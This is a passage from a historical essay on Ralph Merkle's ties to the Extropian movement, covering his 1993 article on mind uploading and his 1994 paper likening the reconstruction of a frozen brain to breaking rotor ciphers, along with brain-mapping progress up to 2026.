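# Ralph Merkle and the Extropian movement

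## The Extropian movement and Merkle's part in it

Ralph Merkle (born 1952) is an American computer scientist and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over a line anyone can tap. During the 1990s he also wrote and spoke for the Extropians, a small, mostly Californian group who hoped to use technology to stop ageing, raise human intelligence and eventually leave the biological body. Extropianism was an optimistic, largely libertarian form of transhumanism, a family of philosophies holding that people can and should use science to move beyond their biological limits. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

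### The magazine, the Institute and the conferences

The Extropian movement grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine first published in the autumn of 1988 by Max O'Connor and Tom Bell, two graduate students at the University of Southern California. They printed fifty copies of the first issue, according to *The Subculture*, a later history of the group. O'Connor, who soon took the name Max More, had studied at Oxford and, according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, was one of the pioneers of cryonics in England. Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, had coined the word "extropy" in January 1988 as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

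The magazine ran for 17 issues and ended in 1996. *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (Deku-shrub, 2017) gives its first subtitle as "Vaccine for Future Shock" and a later one as "Journal of Transhumanist Thought". In issue 6 (1990), More published the essay that defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies aiming at a "posthuman condition". The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki entry on the magazine, includes a long series on neural networks, articles on privately produced law and electronic cash, a proposal for betting markets on scientific questions, and reviews of science fiction. Much of the magazine's content was political. The Extropians distrusted the state and favoured "spontaneous order", meaning order that arises from free exchange without a central planner.

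Accounts of when the Extropy Institute was founded differ by up to four years. *The Subculture*, Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* and the biography in Munk Debates' *Max More* all give 1990. The Institute's own *Transhumanist FAQ*, from about 2003, gives 1988, but that is the year the magazine began. More (1997), in the mission statement *Extropy Institute*, wrote that it was "founded in 1992 as an outgrowth of the Extropy journal". The magazine supports 1992. Issue 9 carried a notice by More titled "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches", next to version 2.0 of the Extropian Principles, his summary of the movement's values. Version 2.01, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, is dated 7 August 1992 and signed by More as the Institute's executive director. The best date for the formal launch is therefore 1992, though More and Bell may well have worked under the name before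 then.

An email list had already started in 1991, and for many members it was the centre of the movement. Few of its early messages survive. In Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, Giulio Prisco, a member since the 1990s, quotes another member, the cryptographer Hal Finney, as saying that the list began with a policy of near-secrecy about its archives and that much of the discussion was lost as a result. The volunteers' archive starts in 1996, so whether Merkle posted anything in the first five years is an open question.

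Extropy Institute then began holding conferences. Its *Conferences & Summits* starts with Extro 1, in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994, though some accounts put the first conference in 1992. The opening date it gives for Extro 1, 20 April, looks like a typo. Whitaker (1994), in *(Fwd) PARTY*, an invitation sent to the Extropians' list the day before the event, has the conference running from 30 April to 1 May at the Sheraton hotel. Four more followed, in Santa Monica in 1995, San Jose in 1997, Berkeley in 1999 and San Jose again in 2001. The keynote speakers included Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and Eric Drexler, the leading theorist of nanotechnology. The conferences were small, with 165 people attending Extro 3 in 1997. The Institute's board closed the organisation in 2006, and Reason's *Extropy Institute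 Closes* credited it with "hard ground-breaking intellectual work".

### Uploading, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Merkle's contributions all touch on three technologies that the Extropians discussed constantly. None of them existed in the form its advocates had in mind.

Uploading means copying the structure of a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. In *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) suggested that if researchers learned to model small units of the brain, they could rebuild a whole person in a computer, possibly before anyone knew how to design a human-level intelligence from scratch.

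Cryonics means storing a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Its advocates accept that freezing does damage, but are betting that it is the kind that can be repaired. According to the Institute's FAQ, microscopy of frozen tissue shows mostly large cracks between cells, with edges that fit together like jigsaw pieces, and relatively little disruption inside the cells. If that is right, the tissue still contains the information needed to repair it.

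Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of products by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design calls for them. Drexler set out the idea for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked through the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Supporters point to living cells as proof that molecular machines are possible, since cells store energy, build large structures and copy themselves. According to the FAQ, a working technology could arrive in as little as ten years, though 20 or 25 seemed more likely.

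The Extropians saw these as parts of one programme, because each made up for a weakness in another. For people who die before medicine can cure ageing, cryonics offers a way to wait. Cryonics is useless without a means of undoing both the freezing damage and whatever killed the patient, so the FAQ proposes robots small enough to enter a single cell and repair it. Nanotechnology would also supply computers millions of times denser than those of the day, and uploading would need computers of roughly that kind. Uploading offers a second way to revive the frozen patient. If the structure of the brain can be read, a computer could run the mind even if nobody can restore the body. This depends on pattern identity, the philosophical claim that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern does.

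Every step has to work for revival to succeed, and the FAQ concedes that the chance is "small but finite". It argues that burial and cremation offer no chance. Some of the movement's most eminent guests evidently found this persuasive. Drexler and Minsky both announced at Extro 3 that they had arranged for their own cryonic suspension, and More (1997) wrote to the email list afterwards that he was delighted.

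### How Merkle came to these subjects

Merkle made his reputation in cryptography. In 1974, for a course project at Berkeley, he proposed a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. The resulting paper appeared only in 1978. By then Merkle was a doctoral student at Stanford under Martin Hellman, who had developed public-key cryptography with Whitfield Diffie by a different approach. After some years managing compiler development at the computer maker Elxsi, Merkle joined Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto, in 1988. He continued to design ciphers there, but more and more of his published work was on nanotechnology.

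Merkle had been writing about brains for six years by the time his name appeared in *Extropy* in 1993, so the Extropians did not convert him to their cause. He published "Reverse Engineering the Brain" in 1987, a year before the magazine's first issue. In October 1988 he estimated the number of bytes in human memory for the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, and in 1989 he wrote a PARC technical report on how to analyse neural structures on a large scale. His paper on the technical feasibility of cryonics appeared in the journal *Medical Hypotheses* in 1992. He also had other outlets for these interests in 1993, when the September issue of *Cryonics*, the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, led with his "Technical Estimates of Success in Cryonics".

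Merkle made little use of cryptography in his writing for the Extropians, although his old field might have seemed the more natural link to the movement. The Extropians overlapped with the cypherpunks, activists who wanted to protect privacy with strong encryption, and Whitaker's party invitation went to both groups' mailing lists. *Extropy* published Finney's writing on electronic cash and devoted much of issue 15 to digital money, which depends on the kind of cryptography that Merkle helped to invent. Merkle wrote nothing on the subject for the magazine. Only the 1994 conference paper drew on cryptography, and it did so to explain how one might reconstruct a frozen brain.

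### The documented ties

Four contributions by Merkle are on record. Filiss's *Uploading*, an essay sceptical of the idea, gives the year and page numbers of the first. *Extropy #17 on ExI web site* (More, 1996) announced the issue that contained the third.

| Date | Contribution | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | "Uploading Consciousness", an article | *Extropy* 11, pages 5–8 | Reboil; Filiss |
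| 30 April to 1 May 1994 | "Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation", a paper | Extro 1, Sunnyvale | Extropy Institute; Whitaker |
| September 1996 | "Nanotechnology Conference Report", an article | *Extropy* 17 | Reboil; More |
| 9 to 10 August 1997 | Panel, "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?" | Extro 3, San Jose | Extropy Institute |

Merkle includes the conference paper among his publications but neither of the magazine articles, which suggests that he thought of them as lighter work.

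The panel is the least known of the four. Minsky chaired it, and the other members were Hanson, the computer engineer Carl Feynman and the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss. They discussed whether machine intelligence would arrive gradually or suddenly. In *EXTRO-3*, an account posted to the email list, the English visitor Reynolds (1997) described the general mood as gloomy about progress in AI. According to Reynolds, Merkle proposed to solve the problem with nanotechnology, though Reynolds could not tell whether he was joking. Two sentences from one listener are weak evidence of anyone's views, but they do show what the audience expected Merkle to talk about. *my EXTRO 3 perspective*, another visitor's diary of the weekend, records that Merkle had lunch on Sunday with Drexler and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute.

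There is little trace of Merkle in the movement beyond these four. *Extropy* ran long interviews with the computer scientist Mark Miller and the gerontologist Roy Walford, among others, but none with Merkle. He is missing from the magazine's forum on automated police and defence systems in issue 12 and from its round of forecasts in issue 15, though Drexler contributed to both. He gave no talk at the conferences of 1995, 1999 or 2001. In 1998 Hanson organised a debate, partly on the Extropians' list, about the "singularity", the idea that machines cleverer than people would make the future impossible to predict. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the people Hanson invited in rough alphabetical order, and Merkle does not appear between Peter McCluskey and Mark Miller, where his name would fall.

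One piece of rhetoric did last, a "payoff matrix" for cryonics that the Institute's FAQ credits Merkle with popularising. It is a table with two choices and two outcomes. Someone who signs up lives if cryonics works and is dead if it fails, while someone who does not sign up is dead either way. The table is easy to remember, but it leaves out the price and the odds, which are what most doubters want to argue about. The FAQ also repeats Merkle's description of the proper clinical trial of cryonics, in which researchers would freeze a group of patients, wait 150 years and see how many they could revive, with everyone who was not frozen as the control group. More and Natasha Vita-More, another leading Extropian, later included Merkle's chapter "Uploading" in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), which they edited.

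### Contributor or member?

*The Subculture* goes further and names Merkle among the notable subscribers to the early magazine. It gives no source, and the other famous subscriber it names in the same sentence, the physicist Richard Feynman, died in February 1988, months before the first issue came out. *The Subculture* probably confuses him with his son, Carl Feynman, who sat beside Merkle on the 1997 panel and, as *extropy magazine review* points out, wrote a comic advertisement for *Extropy*. Merkle may still have subscribed, but the error means that the claim needs support from another source, and so far it has none.

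Merkle's two articles do not make him an Extropian, since *Extropy* also published established academics such as the economists Julian Simon and Lawrence White. A subscription would not have made him one either. *Extropy Institute information* (More 1997) offered formal membership for $30 a year to anyone who shared the Institute's goals. No membership record for Merkle has surfaced, and the FAQ's lists of directors, advisers and active helpers do not include him, although they cover only the period around 2003.

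According to the FAQ, people decide for themselves whether to use the name "extropian transhumanist", depending on whether they share the values in the Principles. No statement by Merkle accepting or rejecting the name has come to light. He plainly shared the Extropians' hopes for cryonics and nanotechnology, but whether he shared their politics is unknown because he wrote nothing about politics for them. He did join Alcor, where he has served on the board of directors and which More ran from 2011 to 2020.

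## The 1993 article on uploading in Extropy magazine

"Uploading Consciousness", the first of Merkle's two articles for *Extropy*, is four pages long. In it, Merkle argues that a computer with about 10¹⁸ bits of memory and a speed of about 10¹⁶ operations a second could run a human mind, and that the result would be the same person.

The article is reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* as Merkle's chapter "Uploading", with a note that it first appeared in *Extropy* 11. The text looks unrevised apart from the shorter title. Merkle gives his age as 41, his age in 1993, and cites nothing later than 1991. The chapter also contains all the figures and the short piece of dialogue that Filiss took from the magazine.

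Merkle opens with a short proof that a computer can model the behaviour of a brain. The brain is a material object, the laws of physics describe how material objects behave, and a computer can model those laws. He says nobody has done it because it would take a very big computer and a very detailed description of the brain, and the only known ways to get that description destroy the brain. Most people and the courts object to this, so Merkle proposes waiting until the patient is legally dead. Short-term memory would probably be gone by then, much as a computer loses its working memory when the power fails, but the brain's wiring and long-term memories should last for a while.

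The proof leaves open how much detail the model needs and whether a model of someone's behaviour is that person. Merkle spends most of the article on the first question and about a page on the second.

### What to record

Merkle starts by estimating how much information it would take to describe every atom in a brain. A brain is about 0.1 metres across, and working out which chemical bonds an atom has formed requires knowing its position to within about 0.01 nanometres, or one part in 10¹⁰. That takes 33 bits for each of three coordinates. A few more bits identify the element, so each atom needs about 100 bits and the brain's 10²⁶ atoms need 10²⁸. Merkle expected engineers to be able to store one bit per atom by some time between 2010 and 2020. At that density, the record would fill a little over 100 litres.

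Most of this atom-by-atom detail is unnecessary. A water molecule takes 300 bits to describe atom by atom but only about 150 as a unit, made up of 99 for its position, 20 for its type and 30 for its orientation. A protein with thousands of atoms also takes about 150 bits, because proteins usually fold into one favoured shape. Merkle then leaves out individual molecules too. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, all do the same job, and a nerve cell's shape and connections are enough to describe what it does. He allows 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, which gives a total of 10¹⁷ bits.

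Merkle holds that a description of a person must be detailed enough to capture long-term memory, because a coarser one would leave out part of the person. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle (1988) had already reported an estimate of how much people remember, based on the work of Thomas Landauer at Bell Communications Research. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory would raise the score, and a comparison group who had never seen the material was used to measure guessing. People remembered about two bits for each second they had spent learning, whatever the material. Over a lifetime that comes to a little more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

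| What the description covers | Bits | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Every atom | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ atoms at 100 bits each |
| Every neuron, synapse and nerve impulse | 10¹⁸ | Merkle's allowance for uploading |
| Every synapse | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ synapses at 100 bits each |
| Synapses of the cortex, as memory | 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, at one bit |
| What people demonstrably remember | 10⁹ | Two bits a second for a lifetime |

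The lowest figure is of little use for uploading. Landauer measured how much people could retrieve from memory, not how the brain stores it, and until someone works out the code, a scanner has to record the whole storage medium. Merkle points out that the experiments also left out skills such as riding a bicycle. He settles on 10¹⁸ bits, a billion times Landauer's figure, and compares people who would want the atom-by-atom version to buyers of gold-plated speaker cables.

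### How to read a brain

The article gives the scanner a joke name, the "Mark 7 Neural Analysis System", but doesn't explain how it would work. Merkle had worked out an explanation four years earlier in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), a technical report for Xerox PARC in which he asked what it would take to map every connection in a human brain using foreseeable improvements to existing equipment.

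The first step is to cut the brain into about 70,000 slices, each one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick and roughly 14 by 18 centimetres. The largest slices anyone had made at that thickness were 12 by 16 millimetres, so Merkle sketched a diamond-bladed cutting machine that would work like a delicatessen meat slicer.

Electron microscopes then photograph the slices. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 100 nanometres across, and Merkle reasoned that a computer could follow their outlines reliably at a resolution of 10 nanometres. At that resolution the brain contains 1.3 × 10²¹ points. Since each slice is 100 points thick, the microscope has to view it from about 300 angles for a computer to reconstruct its interior, as a CAT scanner does. Merkle assumed 1,000 microscopes running for three years. Each would have 2.4 milliseconds to photograph a square 100 microns wide, so the slices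 would have to move continuously, perhaps on a spinning disc, while the electron beam tracked them.

The raw images would come to about 10²² bits, more than Merkle thought anyone could store within 20 years. Software would therefore trace the neurons as the images arrived and keep only a "stick figure" of each, with its branches, its type, its connections and an estimate of their strength. The stick figures would need 10¹⁷ bits, at 100 bits per synapse, a figure he used again in 1993.

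Merkle put the cost at less than a billion dollars within 10 to 20 years, half of it for microscopes. At the prices of the time, the computing alone would have cost $340 billion. He assumed computing would become 100 times cheaper every decade, reducing this to $34 million in 20 years. An appendix lists 20 assumptions, two of which have since proved problematic. The tracing software did not exist, though Merkle judged it "close" to the state of the art. The plan also needed chemical stains to show which signalling molecules each synapse uses, and he had not looked into the problems of using many stains at once.

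None of this requires a theory of how the mind works. In June 1989, on a cryonics mailing list, Thomas Donaldson questioned the value of comparing brains with computers. Merkle replied that engineers could work out what each small region of the brain does, copy its function, and connect the copies the way the originals are connected, even if the "grand pattern" remained a mystery.

### How fast the computer must be

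Merkle estimates the brain's speed in three ways. The simplest is to multiply 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 impulses a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. The second starts from the retina, which neuroscientists understand fairly well. Each of its million output fibres carries the result of about 10,000 additions a second, so the retina performs about 10¹⁰ additions a second. The brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

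The third method uses energy, and Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, set it out in full. The brain consumes about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful computation. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with a gap every millimetre or so, and an impulse travels by jumping from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a short stretch of membrane, which the cell then has to recharge like a capacitor. From the area of the membrane Merkle calculated a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads, and the voltage is about 0.11 volts. The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the voltage squared:

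½ × (9 × 10⁻¹³) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per jump

10 watts ÷ (5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses, which textbooks did not give. He estimated it from the time people take to recognise an image, about 100 milliseconds. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses and travels perhaps 100 millimetres. This suggests one synapse per millimetre, which makes a jump roughly equal to an operation. This is the weakest step, because a nerve fibre branching among its neighbours can form many synapses within a millimetre. Merkle concluded that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second.

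In the *Extropy* article, Merkle instead calculates the energy from the number of sodium channels at each gap. He gets 3.2 × 10⁻¹² joules per jump, about 600 times as much, which lowers the limit to 3.1 × 10¹² jumps a second. The lower energy figure had already appeared in the text Merkle posted to a newsgroup in June 1989. It is also more believable, because the 1993 method assumes that 60,000 channels stay open for a full millisecond with the full voltage across them, which would move about 500 times the charge that the membrane in the 1989 calculation needs. The discrepancy does not affect the article's conclusion, because Merkle ignores the energy limit and uses his highest estimate, 10¹⁶, to be safe.

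### Why the copy should count as the person

Merkle concedes that the model would come to behave differently from the original brain over time. Some physical events are random, and small errors grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until the model and the brain do plainly different things. The upload might make a different choice where the person would have decided on a whim.

Merkle answers that brains already tolerate this kind of disturbance. Temperature, cosmic rays, last night's dinner and a glass of beer all alter what a brain does next, and tens of thousands of neurons can die without the person noticing. If uploading changes a person less than a beer or a night's sleep does, he sees little reason to say it has replaced them with a fake.

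He proposes a variation on the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human being by talking to it. If outsiders can't detect a difference and the upload doesn't feel one, there probably isn't one. In the article's dialogue, a newly uploaded patient who wants to get back to a simulated orgy confirms being the same person.

The comparison with a beer shows that a copy need not be exact, but not that a sufficiently good copy is the original, because someone who drinks a beer keeps the same brain and someone who is uploaded does not. The conversational test has also become less convincing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the causes inside it. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary.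 The model could write convincingly in that person's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. A few friendly questions would not reveal that it was a simulation. Merkle's upload has a better claim because it copies the causes, but the evidence for that comes from the scan, and the conversation adds little.

### The dispute over pattern identity

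Filiss mainly criticises Moravec, who had given the fullest defence of pattern identity, and uses Merkle's article for the practical details. Moravec argued that the body constantly replaces its matter while the person remains, so identity must depend on the pattern. Filiss replies that the pattern also changes while the person remains, as when someone loses a thousand neurons to drugs. Merkle uses almost the same fact for the opposite purpose, and his argument is stronger on this point because Filiss's example refutes only a strict theory on which any change of pattern ends the person. Merkle's view requires only a close match.

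Filiss also objects that the theory ignores chemistry. Neurons and computers are made of different substances with different properties. He thinks it is a mistake to treat a person like a message that can be copied from one medium to another, because a person, unlike a message, is the thing itself and not a symbol.

The best reply to this comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), who points out in *Mind Uploading* that some properties survive simulation, such as being a computer, while others, such as a rainstorm's wetness, do not. To find out whether consciousness survives, he imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness must either vanish at some point, fade gradually or remain throughout. It would be very strange if a single neuron made the difference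 between a full mental life and none. If consciousness faded, there would be people who had lost all experience of colour, for example, but sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most likely remains, and that what the parts are made of does not matter.

A defender of Filiss can still reject Chalmers's argument, because it assumes that a device can reproduce everything important that a neuron does, which nobody has shown. It is also possible, though hard to believe, that people could be badly wrong about their own experience.

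Filiss also worries that emotions involve the heart, breathing and glands as well as the brain. Including these would add to Merkle's estimates, which cover only the nervous system, but his worry is not an objection in principle, since a computer could model them too.

Filiss's claim that no test could confirm a transfer is much stronger. A perfect copy would claim to be the original whether or not the original had survived, so Merkle's upload saying "I'm me" is no evidence of a transfer. Chalmers's analysis supports Filiss on this point. An exact twin would have the same organisation as you and the same kind of consciousness, but if someone killed you, you would still be dead. So even if uploads are conscious, they may not be the people they were copied from.

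Chalmers gives one argument on each side. In the first, a scanner copies Dave and leaves his brain intact. Most people would say that the biological Dave is the real one and the digital Dave a copy, and it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into Dave. In the second, surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill him, so the artificial Dave at the end is still Dave, and doing it all in a few seconds, or instantly, should make no difference.

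Chalmers thinks the best answer to the first argument is that Dave survives as both, like a person whose two brain hemispheres end up in separate bodies. He thinks the best answer to the second is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace it plank by plank, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

In Merkle's procedure, technicians take apart a dead brain and the model starts up later, with no intermediate stages. This kind of uploading has the weakest case for survival. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive it but would hesitate to try it himself, and he is reasonably confident only about gradual replacement. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that he cites, 38 per cent thought that a person would survive teleportation into new matter and 31 per cent thought that the person would die. Merkle's remark that the grounds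 for objection are "getting rather slim" was therefore too confident. However, his patients are already legally dead and have less to lose than a healthy volunteer. Their alternative would be to wait for someone to repair and revive the original brain, and Chalmers compares such a revival to waking from a long coma.

### Brain mapping and emulation in 2025 and 2026

Merkle's data estimate has held up better than his timetable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or about 2 × 10²² bits, compared with Merkle's 10²². Using the same resolution makes a close match almost automatic, but Merkle deserves credit for choosing one that researchers still use for such estimates.

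Merkle expected a complete map of a human brain to be affordable by about 2009. By 2025, the largest human sample mapped in such detail was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The largest mouse sample was also a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

Software caused much of the delay. Programs that trace neurons make mistakes that people have to correct, and in mammals this proofreading has accounted for more than 95 per cent of the cost of a map. Better AI has recently cut the cost of proofreading to about that of taking the images. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first map of a roundworm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion,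 compared with Merkle's budget of $1 billion.

His advice to start with something small, such as a fruit fly, was sound. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* presents a map of all of the roughly 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, describe it as joint work by Janelia, Google and others.

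Researchers have also begun to run such maps. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons and about 50 million synapses in March 2026. When connected to a simulated body, the model made it walk, turn and groom its antennae. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold, so the result favours Merkle's bet that one can ignore most of what goes on inside a cell. However, the connections never change, and the fly cannot form memories. A human upload built the same way might talk like the original person for a moment, but it could not learn anything new.

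Merkle's figure for speed still looks reasonable. Zanichelli and colleagues allow between 300,000 and 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron in a mouse. Multiplying by the number of human neurons gives between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, somewhat above Merkle's estimate, and a memory of 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ bits, well below it. Human neurons may need more. Memory and the connections between chips are now tighter limits than processing speed. Merkle predicted that the whole machine would fit into a cubic centimetre early in this century, but one of the best current processors holds 288 gigabytes, so storing his 10¹⁸ bits would take more than 400,000 of them.

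Nobody yet knows whether 100 bits per synapse is enough, because nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. Electron microscopes show the shape of a neuron but very little about its signalling molecules, receptors or ion channels. Zanichelli and colleagues write that hormones, direct electrical junctions between cells, and the brain's non-neuronal cells may also matter. Merkle's plan also depends on these details surviving death and freezing. He discussed the problem of reading a damaged brain the following year, at Extro 1.

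## The 1994 paper on reconstructing a frozen brain

In *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (1994), Merkle argued that working out the original structure of a frozen brain is much like breaking a code. The paper appeared in the proceedings of Extro 1, and the version now online is lightly revised.

Merkle begins by conceding that nobody will ever revive a cryonics patient by thawing. Freezing cracks the tissue, so a warmed patient would fall into pieces. The chemicals that limit ice formation probably poison some enzymes, and they may not reach every part of a nerve cell, which leaves small regions with worse ice damage. Many patients also go some time without blood flow before being frozen, and their mitochondria are likely to be swollen and torn. Yet after reading the literature on this damage, Merkle concluded that cryonics "would almost surely work".

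His reason is that doctors would still have to know where each molecule belonged, even with molecular nanotechnology that could move any molecule to its proper place. Almost everyone at a 1993 conference on molecular nanotechnology expected it to arrive eventually.

### Information-theoretic death

Merkle considers a patient dead, and so beyond help, only when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that they can no longer be recovered, even in principle. He published this definition in 1992 and repeats it in *Information-Theoretic Death*, a page on his website.

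Merkle compares ordinary clinical death to switching off a computer, and information-theoretic death to dissolving it in acid. A computer that falls out of a speeding car stops working, but its data are still on the disk, and an engineer could read them even if the disk were bent. Acid would destroy the data, just as cremation destroys a brain so completely that no technology could be used to work out how it was wired.

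Merkle thought that freezing a brain under good conditions was closer to switching off a computer. Even after hours without blood flow, and after freezing, microscopes show the cells, the paths of their fibres and the synapses. A connection can also leave more than one trace. When an accident crushes a nerve, for example, the sheath around it may survive and guide the new fibre back to its old target.

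The definition is clear but hard to apply. Recovering a memory would prove that the information had survived, but failing to recover it would not prove it was lost, since a later technology might succeed. Merkle concluded that critics should be slow to declare the information lost, though the same uncertainty should also make supporters slow to claim that it has survived.

### The rotor example

Merkle used rotor machines, cipher machines such as the German Enigma, to show how much a codebreaker can recover from a scrambled message. A rotor is a disc with 26 electrical contacts on each face, one for each letter. Wires inside connect each contact on one face to a contact on the other, so a current that enters at P might leave at H. The machine passes the current through several rotors and turns them between letters, which keeps changing the substitution. In Merkle's example, the codebreaker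 has the enciphered text and knows how the rotors turn, but not how they are wired.

Merkle shrinks the alphabet to five letters and describes the wiring of one rotor with a matrix of 0s and 1s. With a row for each enciphered letter and a column for each plain letter, his example looks like this:

| Enciphered letter | Plain A | Plain B | Plain C | Plain D | Plain E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
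| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A plain A becomes C, B becomes A, C becomes E, D stays D and E becomes B. The matrix for every real rotor has a single 1 in each row and column.

The codebreaker can recognise a correct solution because some letters are much more common than others in English, where E appears far more often than B. Deciphering with the right wiring restores this unevenness, while a wrong wiring mixes common and rare letters as the rotors turn, so all the letters appear about equally often.

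Trying every wiring is hopeless because a 26-letter rotor has 26! possible wirings, or about 4 × 10²⁶, and three rotors together have about 7 × 10⁷⁹. A nearly correct guess doesn't help either, because moving a few wires can change the whole output.

Merkle's way round this is to let the matrix hold probabilities. If the codebreaker knows nothing about a five-letter rotor, every cell contains 0.2. Later, the matrix might give an enciphered C a 40 per cent chance of standing for A and a 15 per cent chance of standing for each of the other letters. Every C in the message then counts as 0.4 of an A and 0.15 of each of the rest. Adding these fractions up over the whole message gives a set of letter frequencies, even though the codebreaker has not yet settled the position of a single wire. The search then goes as follows:

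1. Decipher the message with 0.2 in every cell. Each letter makes up 20 per cent of the result.
2. Make one connection slightly more likely and the others slightly less so.
3. Decipher the message again. If the letters now make up, say, 22, 20, 20, 19 and 19 per cent, they are less evenly distributed, so keep the change. If they are more even than before, undo it.
4. Repeat until the cells approach 0 or 1.

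Merkle compares this to the children's game in which the seeker hears "warmer" or "colder" after every step. With three full-sized rotors, the codebreaker gradually adjusts 2,028 numbers instead of testing 10⁷⁹ combinations. The method is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the description of a system that makes the observed data most probable. How unevenly the letters are distributed serves as a simple proxy for that probability.

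Merkle's outline doesn't mention that a working program has to start from slightly uneven guesses. If all three matrices contain only equal values, changing one of them has no effect, because the other two still spread every letter evenly across the alphabet. Merkle reports that in the late 1970s a method of this type, running on a rather small computer, broke a machine with three independent 26-letter rotors, though the task becomes rapidly harder with more rotors.

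### Applying the method to a brain

For a brain, the enciphered message is a list of the type and position of every atom in the frozen tissue. Merkle assumed that future instruments could produce this list. In a longer article, which *Cryonics* published in two parts in 1994, he allowed ten atoms to store each bit. The record would then fill a little over a cubic metre, about ten times the volume he had given in *Extropy*.

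Software would then use the list to identify what Merkle calls local neuronal structure, meaning where each fibre leads and which cells each synapse joins. Well-preserved tissue would allow only one reasonable reading. In damaged tissue a fibre might have two possible targets, and the software would give each a probability, as the codebreaker does with an uncertain wire.

Merkle uses the visual system to show how the software could correct its guesses. The software would present an image to a simulation of the patient's retina and follow the signals through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex. Neuroscientists know roughly how that area responds to a spot of light, a line or a moving line. If the simulated response looked wrong, the software would shift the probabilities slightly and try again. The image corresponds to the original message, the response to the enciphered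 text, and the wiring to the key. Other regions also have characteristic patterns of activity, so Merkle expects the same procedure to work throughout the cortex.

This relies on redundancy, meaning the wiring must follow regular patterns. Merkle's best evidence for it is that an infant brain starts with only a rough wiring diagram and corrects it as signals come in. Individual cells detect that they have the wrong connections and change shape or die. Merkle reasons that if a cell can find such mistakes from local information, a computer can too.

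Merkle expected the method either to succeed or to fail completely. If the initial information is good enough for one improvement, that improvement makes the next one easier to find, and the search usually runs to the end. If the information is too confused for even a first improvement, the search never starts. He linked this to work by Tad Hogg and colleagues on constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that obey a set of rules. They reported that the hardest cases cluster around an abrupt transition between problems with too few rules and problems with too many. A note in the online version records that Hogg has since commented on the cryonics problem itself, but does not give his conclusion.

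Hogg's finding is less reassuring than Merkle suggests, because it concerns how hard a solution is to find, not whether it is the right one. Problems with too few rules are easy because they have many solutions. If a brain were badly damaged, the software might quickly find a wiring that worked but that no real person had ever had.

### Problems with the analogy

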